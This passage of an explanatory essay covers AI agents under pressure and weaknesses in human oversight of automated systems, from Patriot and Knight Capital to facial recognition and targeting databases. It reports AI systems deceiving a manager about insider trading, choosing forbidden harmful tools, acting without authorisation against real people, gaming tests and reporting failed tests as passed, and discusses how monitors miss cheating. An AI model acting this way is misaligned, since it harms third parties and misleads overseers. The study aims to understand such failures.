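Researchers can also study how pressure affects a model without looking inside it. In an early study, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. The model's manager wrote that the company was doing badly, the model's search for good trades failed, and a colleague predicted a poor quarter. GPT-4 then received a tip about an unannounced merger, with a reminder that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs it traded on the tip, and it usually hid the real reason from its manager.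 It did this less often when the researchers removed sources of pressure.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but later models have shown similar weaknesses. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 979 simulated scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure, including short deadlines, scarce resources and threats to the agent's survival. The agent had two tools for its task. Its instructions explained the harm one would do and warned against using it. The permitted tool always returned an error.

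Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst score for choosing the harmful tool under pressure, at 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 had the best, but it too chose the harmful tool more often as pressure rose. The score for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose from 16 to 59 per cent when the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent name but kept the warning about its consequences, so whether the model avoided the tool seems to have depended heavily on the name.

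An agent could behave this way without fear, because the permitted tool did not work and an agent that cared only about finishing had a reason to use the other one. A deadline frightens a person, but it is also a sign that finishing soon is important, and an agent without emotion can respond to that. Pressure can therefore cause misconduct even in a machine with no emotion-like states. In Hansen and Lee's trading game, higher stakes made almost no difference, but those models had no forbidden shortcut to take.

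*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that emotional context could alter some aspects of how agents made a series of decisions, even when nobody had designed it as an attack.

Models also differ greatly in how much negative emotion they express. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. Gemma 3 27B's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, by which point some of its replies had degenerated into apologies and strings of sad faces. More than 70 per cent of its eight-turn conversations showed strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

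The difference seems to come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma and two rival models, Qwen and OLMo, expressed distress at broadly similar rates. Afterward, Gemma expressed it more often and the other two less often. Developers can therefore create or damage steadiness under pressure, and a buyer cannot assume an agent has it just because the agent is a machine.

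### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic investigated and found two recurring faults. Its models tended to ignore or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

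These faults need different remedies, because a model that mistakes the real internet for a test might stop once it understood that it could hurt somebody, while a reckless model might continue even if it understood this.

In simulations by Sehwag and colleagues, models' behavior differed starkly from their stated knowledge of safety policies. The instructions spelled out the consequences of using the harmful tool, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why some models used it.

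A simple model shows how a judgement of harm can fail to restrain an agent. Suppose that an agent takes a forbidden step when

*T* > *wH*

where *T* is the value it puts on finishing the task, *H* is the harm it expects from the step, and *w* is the weight it gives to harm while working. Asking whether the step is harmful measures *H* but reveals little about *w*. If *T* is 10 and *H* is 50, an agent with a *w* of 1 will refuse and one with a *w* of 0.1 will go ahead, though both give the same answer about harm. More pressure raises *T*, so an agent that refuses on an ordinary day may give in near a deadline.

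How much weight an agent gives to harm may also depend on what it is attending to. A question about harm directs its attention there. During a long task, the agent mostly reads text about the task, such as error messages and records of failed attempts, and nothing may prompt it to consider the victim. In people, pity or dread can do this. An agent that recognizes a harm when asked may therefore still cause it, much as some of Damasio's patients could say which decks of cards were bad and still chose from them.

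A check outside the model could serve in place of emotion. It could block the forbidden step however much the agent valued finishing the task, much as Arkin's governor blocks a shot. But it would work only for steps its designers had thought to forbid.

### Training for calm

The easiest way to try to make a model calmer is through its prompt. Soligo and colleagues added reassuring messages to their puzzles, such as telling Gemma that it was naturally calm. Gemma's average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but about one reply in ten still showed strong distress. Training it to imitate 650 calm replies did not help.

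Another method worked much better. The researchers paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same questions and trained the model to prefer the calm ones. The share of strongly frustrated replies fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The effect extended to subjects the training had not covered, and the model's scores in mathematics and science did not fall. The training was less effective once distress had begun. When the researchers made the model continue from an extremely distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations still showed strong distress.

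Such training might teach a model to hide an emotion-like state instead of removing it. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could in effect train it to deceive. Under "desperate" steering, the model cheated while its text stayed composed, which shows that a hidden state can still drive cheating. Soligo and colleagues found that signs of emotion in Gemma's middle layers had also fallen, so the training apparently changed more than the wording. They are less confident that the same would hold for more capable models, which may be better at controlling what they express.

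Developers could instead monitor the state without changing it, but a simple threshold alarm would work badly. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment, 73 per cent of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated. If one run in ten involved cheating and an alarm set at this level caught every case, it would go off in about 76 of every 100 runs, and about 66 of those alarms would be false. Watching for a rise in task badness within a run works better, but still imperfectly.

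Police officers who practised under return fire became steadier but could still notice that someone was shooting at them. A calm model likewise needs to notice when something is wrong, and ordinary tests may not show whether it can. Qwen reported failed tests as passed on a programming task when its distress was suppressed far enough, but with the same suppression it still solved an honest version of the task in 20 out of 20 attempts, where believing that the tests had passed was correct.

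## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

When Qwen reported failed tests as passed, anyone who read the test results could have seen that they had failed. Most plans for using such agents assume that a person will check their work in this way, but automation bias makes people less reliable at it. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, like a driver who turns into a river because the satnav shows a road there. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't warn them about it.

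### Why people stop checking

The supervisor of a machine that rarely fails will rarely see an error. If the machine makes one error in 10,000 decisions and the supervisor reviews 200 a day, an error comes up about once in 50 working days. The checks in between find nothing, and each one makes the next seem less necessary. A US Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert under these conditions.

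The supervisor of a more accurate machine can therefore catch a smaller share of its errors. If a new version makes half as many errors but its supervisor misses twice the share of them, the same number get through.

Supervisors also lose skill. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reports research finding that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations. Automation is most likely to hand over control in those situations. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft and crashed.

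Confident displays also make errors harder for supervisors to catch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch managers. People found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers had turned to theft and fraud than that the software was wrong.

### The flight-simulator experiments

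The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on target while watching a map and four gauges. They had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

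Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six. Skitka's averages work out as follows:

| Type of event | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about two fifths of the events it failed to announce and followed about two thirds of its false instructions. Students without it hardly ever made mistakes on the same events. But the aid improved performance overall, because it helped on about 11 events and caused harm on about six. If a mistake caused by the aid had been twice as serious as an ordinary one, the aid would have done slightly more harm than good. The overall benefit would also have disappeared if the aid had been wrong or silent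 on about one event in five and the students had relied on it just as much.

On average, these students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at 82 per cent when it gave correct instructions 94 per cent of the time. They erred by leaving the checking to a system they knew was fallible, perhaps because the joystick kept them busy. Students who thought it gave more false instructions obeyed fewer of them.

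Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of students taking part for course credit, who had little reason to be careful. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they had other indicators to check. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. A supervisor's account of having checked may therefore be unreliable.

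### Whether a calm manner earns trust

A calm machine may give low-confidence answers in the same tone as high-confidence ones, so supervisors have one less reason to check. They can see right away that the machine is steady, but they have to compare many of its answers with the truth to learn how accurate it is. They may naturally take its steadiness as a sign of accuracy.

No experiment seems to have given people the same advice from a calm source and an agitated one to see whether they catch its errors. The nearest evidence concerns consistency and tone. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a language model. When the model expressed doubt in the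 first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

These results make it plausible that people trust a calm manner too much, but people can also ignore visible distress. On the Vincennes, a petty officer's growing agitation did not prompt his superior to check the altitude.

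### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias by having 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

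People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these rates measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

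Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

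The cadets had studied military technology and decision-making, which may explain the difference, but the experiment did not vary their training. They were also better at the task. In practice they got 77 per cent correct, while the public got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets also had longer to get used to AI, because they took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022.

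The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and to count keeping that answer as a rejection. It covers 1,592 of the public's easier trials, roughly the number that should have included any AI advice (about 1,560).

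### People supervising language models

A language model can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer, which may make its errors harder to spot than a false gauge warning. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those with error-free advice.

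The training did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. But both groups received AI advice, so the gap between them combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group without AI would have separated these effects.

A supervisor has more to check when an agent carries out a long task than when it gives a single answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to supervisory control, in which they watch the agent and step in. This could reflect justified trust or complacency, and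 the usage figures do not measure how many errors the users missed.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system had the same kind of supervision in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

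Hawley, who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defense system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and hardly any time to decide. Patriot operates in lower airspace, which is full of aircraft and harder to interpret. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

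That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception. The Army came home confident in automatic mode, then cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper. Tests also showed that Patriot sometimes misidentified what it was tracking, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that this information never reached the operators' training. The crews practised routines and learned to trust the system without question.

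On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot air defence system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the programmers had written these criteria to cover missiles from all over the world instead of only those that Iraq might use.

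The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's transponder but got no reply, because the transponder had a fault that the pilot and navigator did not know about. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second type of query. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and launched a missile that killed both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it.

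This was an error of commission, since people decided to fire, but fear may have contributed to it because the crew thought a missile was coming straight at them. An unmanned battery could have taken the risk of waiting, as Arkin recommends, if its designers had programmed it to. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence and that nobody was disciplined.

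Commanders then tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until a person made them ready. Within two weeks, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. In that mode his order amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's own radar picked up a US Navy F-18 instead, and the missile hit it and killed the pilot.

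An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. In his account, the extra check failed because an officer misunderstood what his order would do. A 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, cited by Brookings, gives a different account, in which an operator had a clear chance to refuse Patriot's recommendation to fire but approved it without examining the evidence for himself.

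### Four false alarms for every missile

Even when a system is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false if real targets are rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by American and allied aircraft in 30 days of the war and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile.

Suppose that Patriot detected every real missile but also mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. For each real missile there would be about

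4,000 × 1/1,000 = 4 false alarms,

so only one alarm in five would be genuine. An operator who had heard that the system was right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights might think that an alarm was almost certainly real. To cut false alarms to one for every ten missiles, the system could mistake no more than one flight in 40,000.

Patriot did better than this illustration. American units shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but these were two of their 11 engagements. The board pointed out that each flight could pass several of the 60 or so batteries, so there may have been millions of chances for a mistake.

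Even if the chance that the target is real is only one in five, the crew may be right to fire. By the earlier formula for a figure in a doorway, shooting has the lower expected harm if letting a missile through would do more than four times the harm of destroying a friendly plane. For a plane with two people on board, that means more than eight deaths, and a missile that hit a crowded camp could easily kill more. The arithmetic supports checking alarms more than it supports ignoring them. With working links to headquarters, the crew might have identified the Tornado in the minute they had.

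In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied with a collision warning less often as its false alerts became more frequent. A supervisor may therefore accept a rare false alarm without question but ignore a real alarm that follows many false ones.

### The Navy's use of Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system has much the same capabilities as Patriot, including firing without human input, but the Navy gives people a larger role. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that several trained sailors help identify an aircraft and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may not be working and advises crews to have other aircraft look at the contact.

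This makes blind trust less likely, but it also lets people override a machine that is right. The Vincennes crew did this when they reported a descent that the ship's data contradicted. The manual was written three years after that shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how sailors were trained beforehand. The two services' accidents also cannot show which approach is safer overall, because Patriot and Aegis faced different threats in different airspace.

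### The dispute over Lavender

How long a person spends on a check can matter as much as whether one takes place. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The report also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

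The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the strikes to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept, citing later reporting by the Washington Post.

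If the officers' account is right, the check could not have worked however alert they were, because confirming that a target is a man does not show that he is a militant. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. If Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin are right, slower reviews might not have helped much, because commanders had knowingly accepted the risk of error.

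### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police usually have more time to check a machine's match than an air-defence crew does, but they don't always use it. In Detroit, software matched a poor image from a shop's security camera to Robert Williams's old driving-licence photograph. Police showed his picture, with several others, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him on suspicion of stealing watches from the shop. He was innocent, and spent about 30 hours in custody.

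The contractor's choice added little to the software's match, though it looked like separate evidence. The software had searched a large collection of photographs for a face like the thief's, so anyone comparing Williams with the video was likely to see a resemblance. An alibi or a fingerprint would have been a better check because neither depends on how a person looks.

By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after facial-recognition matches. It reported that basic police work, such as checking alibis, would probably have cleared most of these people before their arrest. Many police departments do not say how often they use the software, so the number of wrongful arrests does not give an error rate. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only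 by a photo line-up.

### The gun alert in Baltimore County

A supervisor can also catch an error without preventing its consequences. On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The school's cameras used software from the company Omnilert to look for guns, and the alert passed through several people:

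1. The software flagged an image of Allen as showing a possible gun.
2. Omnilert's staff reviewed the image and passed it to the school district's security team within seconds.
3. The security team found no weapon and cancelled the alert.
4. The principal, who did not realise this, reported the alert to the school's police officer.
5. The officer called the local police, who arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon.

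Omnilert's reviewers let the false alarm through. The district's security team caught it, but people kept acting on the alarm because the correction did not reach the principal. Sending each cancellation to everyone who had received the alert might have prevented this, whereas adding another reviewer would not have. The district's superintendent said that the software had done its job, which was to alert people so that they could check. That is a fair description of the software, but the process as a whole still led armed police to confront an unarmed boy.

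### How much training and design help

Training prevents some errors, but far from all. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka compared students given ordinary instructions with students also taught about automation bias. The first group obeyed an average of 3.84 of six false instructions, and the second obeyed 2.59, about a third fewer. The training did not reduce errors of omission.

Simpler remedies, such as telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or adding the word "Verify" to each one, did not significantly reduce errors. Working in pairs did not help either, although the second student also had multiplication problems to solve. Mosier and colleagues found that telling professional pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked more and made fewer errors, but they may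 simply have been more careful people.

A more promising method is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Everyone in the aircraft-identification studies did this, and the participants from the general public followed wrong advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for the students in Skitka's first experiment. The tasks were too different to attribute the whole gap to the method. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, tested such methods more directly with 199 people. Forcing people to think before accepting an AI's advice made them follow wrong advice less often than showing them explanations did. They still sometimes followed wrong advice, and they liked the most effective designs least.

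After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot trainees to question how the system classifies targets, and it restricted crews to manual mode when engaging aircraft. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Crews still usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, so the rule for aircraft would not have been enough to protect it.

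## Errors in what the system was told

Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its programmers had made the classification criteria too broad. This was a specification error, since the computer applied those criteria correctly.

People follow faulty instructions too, but they often stop partway. A warehouse worker who finds an order for 1,000 pianos from a village school will probably telephone the school before loading the first lorry, because he knows roughly what a school needs and the order makes him uneasy. A program that fills orders has neither that knowledge nor that unease, so it will ship the pianos unless somebody has added a check for unusual quantities.

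Suppose a worker who repeatedly follows a wrong instruction has a 2 per cent chance each time of becoming uneasy enough to stop and ask. On average, he will follow it about 50 times before asking, while a program without a check will follow it for every order that arrives.

Unease helps only if something looks wrong to whoever is doing the work, and that depends on where the fault lies. The rule may be wrong, the goal may only approximate what people wanted, or the data may be out of date or missing. People may also start using the system in a way its designers assumed they never would.

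### A wrong rule: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the causes in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

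Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order was full.

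In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, because the New York Stock Exchange was about to start a programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work. The flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

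| Time in New York | What happened on 1 August |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's system began sending staff automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before trading opened |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without stopping |
| Around the opening | Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for unmatched trades |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg there too |
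| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders |

In those 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged more than $10 million for each of those minutes. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made more than half of all the trades.

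Knight had not designed the warning e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account for unmatched trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. If the unwanted positions had built up in that account at an even rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. The screen that senior staff watched did not display limits or sound alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

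A frightened trader filling the orders by hand would almost certainly have stopped sooner, probably on the first order, when he noticed that he had bought more than the customer wanted. But his slowness would have protected the firm at least as well as his fear. Even if he had felt nothing, he could not have done this much damage, because four million trades at one every ten seconds would take him more than 460 days without sleep.

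Knight also had human staff, who could feel fear. The SEC did not describe their state of mind, but they could see huge positions building up and were presumably alarmed. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and one of their repairs made the problem worse. Fear could have helped them recognize that something was badly wrong, but they still needed to know what to do about it. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a broken system.

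A simple check could have done the same job without fear. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but nothing passed this information to the router.

### A goal that only approximates what was wanted

Power Peg's fault was in a few lines of code that a programmer could find and correct. Goals are harder to get right, because people often cannot measure what they want and have to give an agent something measurable instead. A school that pays teachers according to exam results may get better results from pupils who have learned little except how to sit the exam. In AI, *reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure without doing what it was meant to measure.

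Suppose a programming agent has to repair a faulty function. It scores 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. An honest repair succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The agent can also write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This code always passes but is useless for anything else.

| What the agent does | Expected score | Chance that the code works for the user |
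|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.3 | 30% |
| Recognises the tests | 1 | 0% |

The option that is worse for the user gets the higher score. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training on this score would therefore teach the agent to cheat, even if it had no malice or fear.

Developers can add hidden checks. If these catch the trick with probability *q* and a caught trick scores 0, cheating has an expected score of 1 − *q*. Honest repair then scores higher only if *q* is above 0.7. On a harder task, where honest repair succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the checks have to catch more than 95 per cent of the tricks. Cheating should therefore be most common on tasks where honest repair is least likely to succeed.

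Measured rates fit this expectation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of runs on a set of difficult AI research tasks, but in less than 1 per cent on a larger and more varied set. The research tasks also differed in that o3 could see how METR calculated the score. One of them was to write a faster program, but o3 instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that.

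*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made existing programming tasks impossible by changing their tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so any agent that passed had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one version of the benchmark.

Newer models have replaced both o3 and GPT-5, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen, a 2026 model. All these results come from tasks that researchers chose or built to elicit cheating, so they overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

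Qwen's cheating may not have been a specification error, because its instructions forbade tampering with the tests. It would count as one only if training had rewarded the model for passing tests by any means, so that cheating served that earlier goal. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not cover how Qwen was trained.

Unease might help here, because the agent can often recognise that a shortcut is unwanted. When METR asked o3 whether such tricks matched what a user would want, it answered no. But steering experiments have shown that emotion-like states can push a model towards cheating as well as away from it, so a developer who wanted to add unease would need to add a kind that discourages cheating.

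### An assumption that stopped holding: Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, traces the failure to an error of about a third of a second in the battery's clock.

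Patriot's computer counted the time since somebody had switched it on, in tenths of a second. To predict a missile's path, it had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Each tenth of a second therefore came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so after *h* hours the clock was slow by

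36,000 × 0.000000095 × *h* ≈ 0.0034 × *h* seconds.

A third of a second matters when the target is a Scud. After Patriot's radar first detected a missile, the computer worked out a small region of sky, the range gate, where the missile should appear next. It then ignored everything outside that region. A slow clock put the region in the wrong place. The GAO calculated the effect:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
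|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, Patriot could no longer track a target because the target fell outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The rounding was harmless under the conditions Patriot's designers expected. The system was meant to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. A battery would move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia the Army kept its batteries running longer in fixed positions, which increased the clock error. Scuds also flew at about five times the speed of sound, so they travelled farther in each fraction of a second that the clock was off.

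The Army had two weeks' notice. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Patriot would lose its target at a shift of 50 per cent, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so the limit was

8 × 50/20 = 20 hours.

Army officials did not do this calculation, because they assumed that nobody else ran Patriot for eight hours or more at a stretch. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not specify how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit.

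Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to do this every eight hours would have kept the range gate usable. A more anxious crew might not have thought of this, since a drifting clock gives no obvious sign of trouble. They might also have been less willing to switch off their radar for a minute when a Scud could arrive at any time.

Worry did cause harm among commanders. American commanders had portable recorders that could have shown how Patriot was performing, but they didn't attach them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders found the drift by using theirs.

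### Out-of-date data: the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times (2026), the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed three new public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

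The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still labelled the building a military target. People briefed on a preliminary military investigation told the newspaper that officers at Central Command, which was running the war, had used this outdated record to set the strike's coordinates.

An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times's account, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

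In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target. If every reviewer consults the same outdated record, repeated reviews add no new evidence, but they can make the record look more reliable than it is.

The military also seems to have had a more general warning. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) places these alerts inside the software that the Pentagon uses to develop targets, which would mean that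 people overrode warnings that the software had displayed.

It would also mean that stale data is only part of the explanation. Going ahead without knowing that a record is old is a mistake, but a commander who knows has accepted a risk to whoever is now in the building. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and, as Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report*, that the United States had acted with "recklessness". The White House rejected the findings, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

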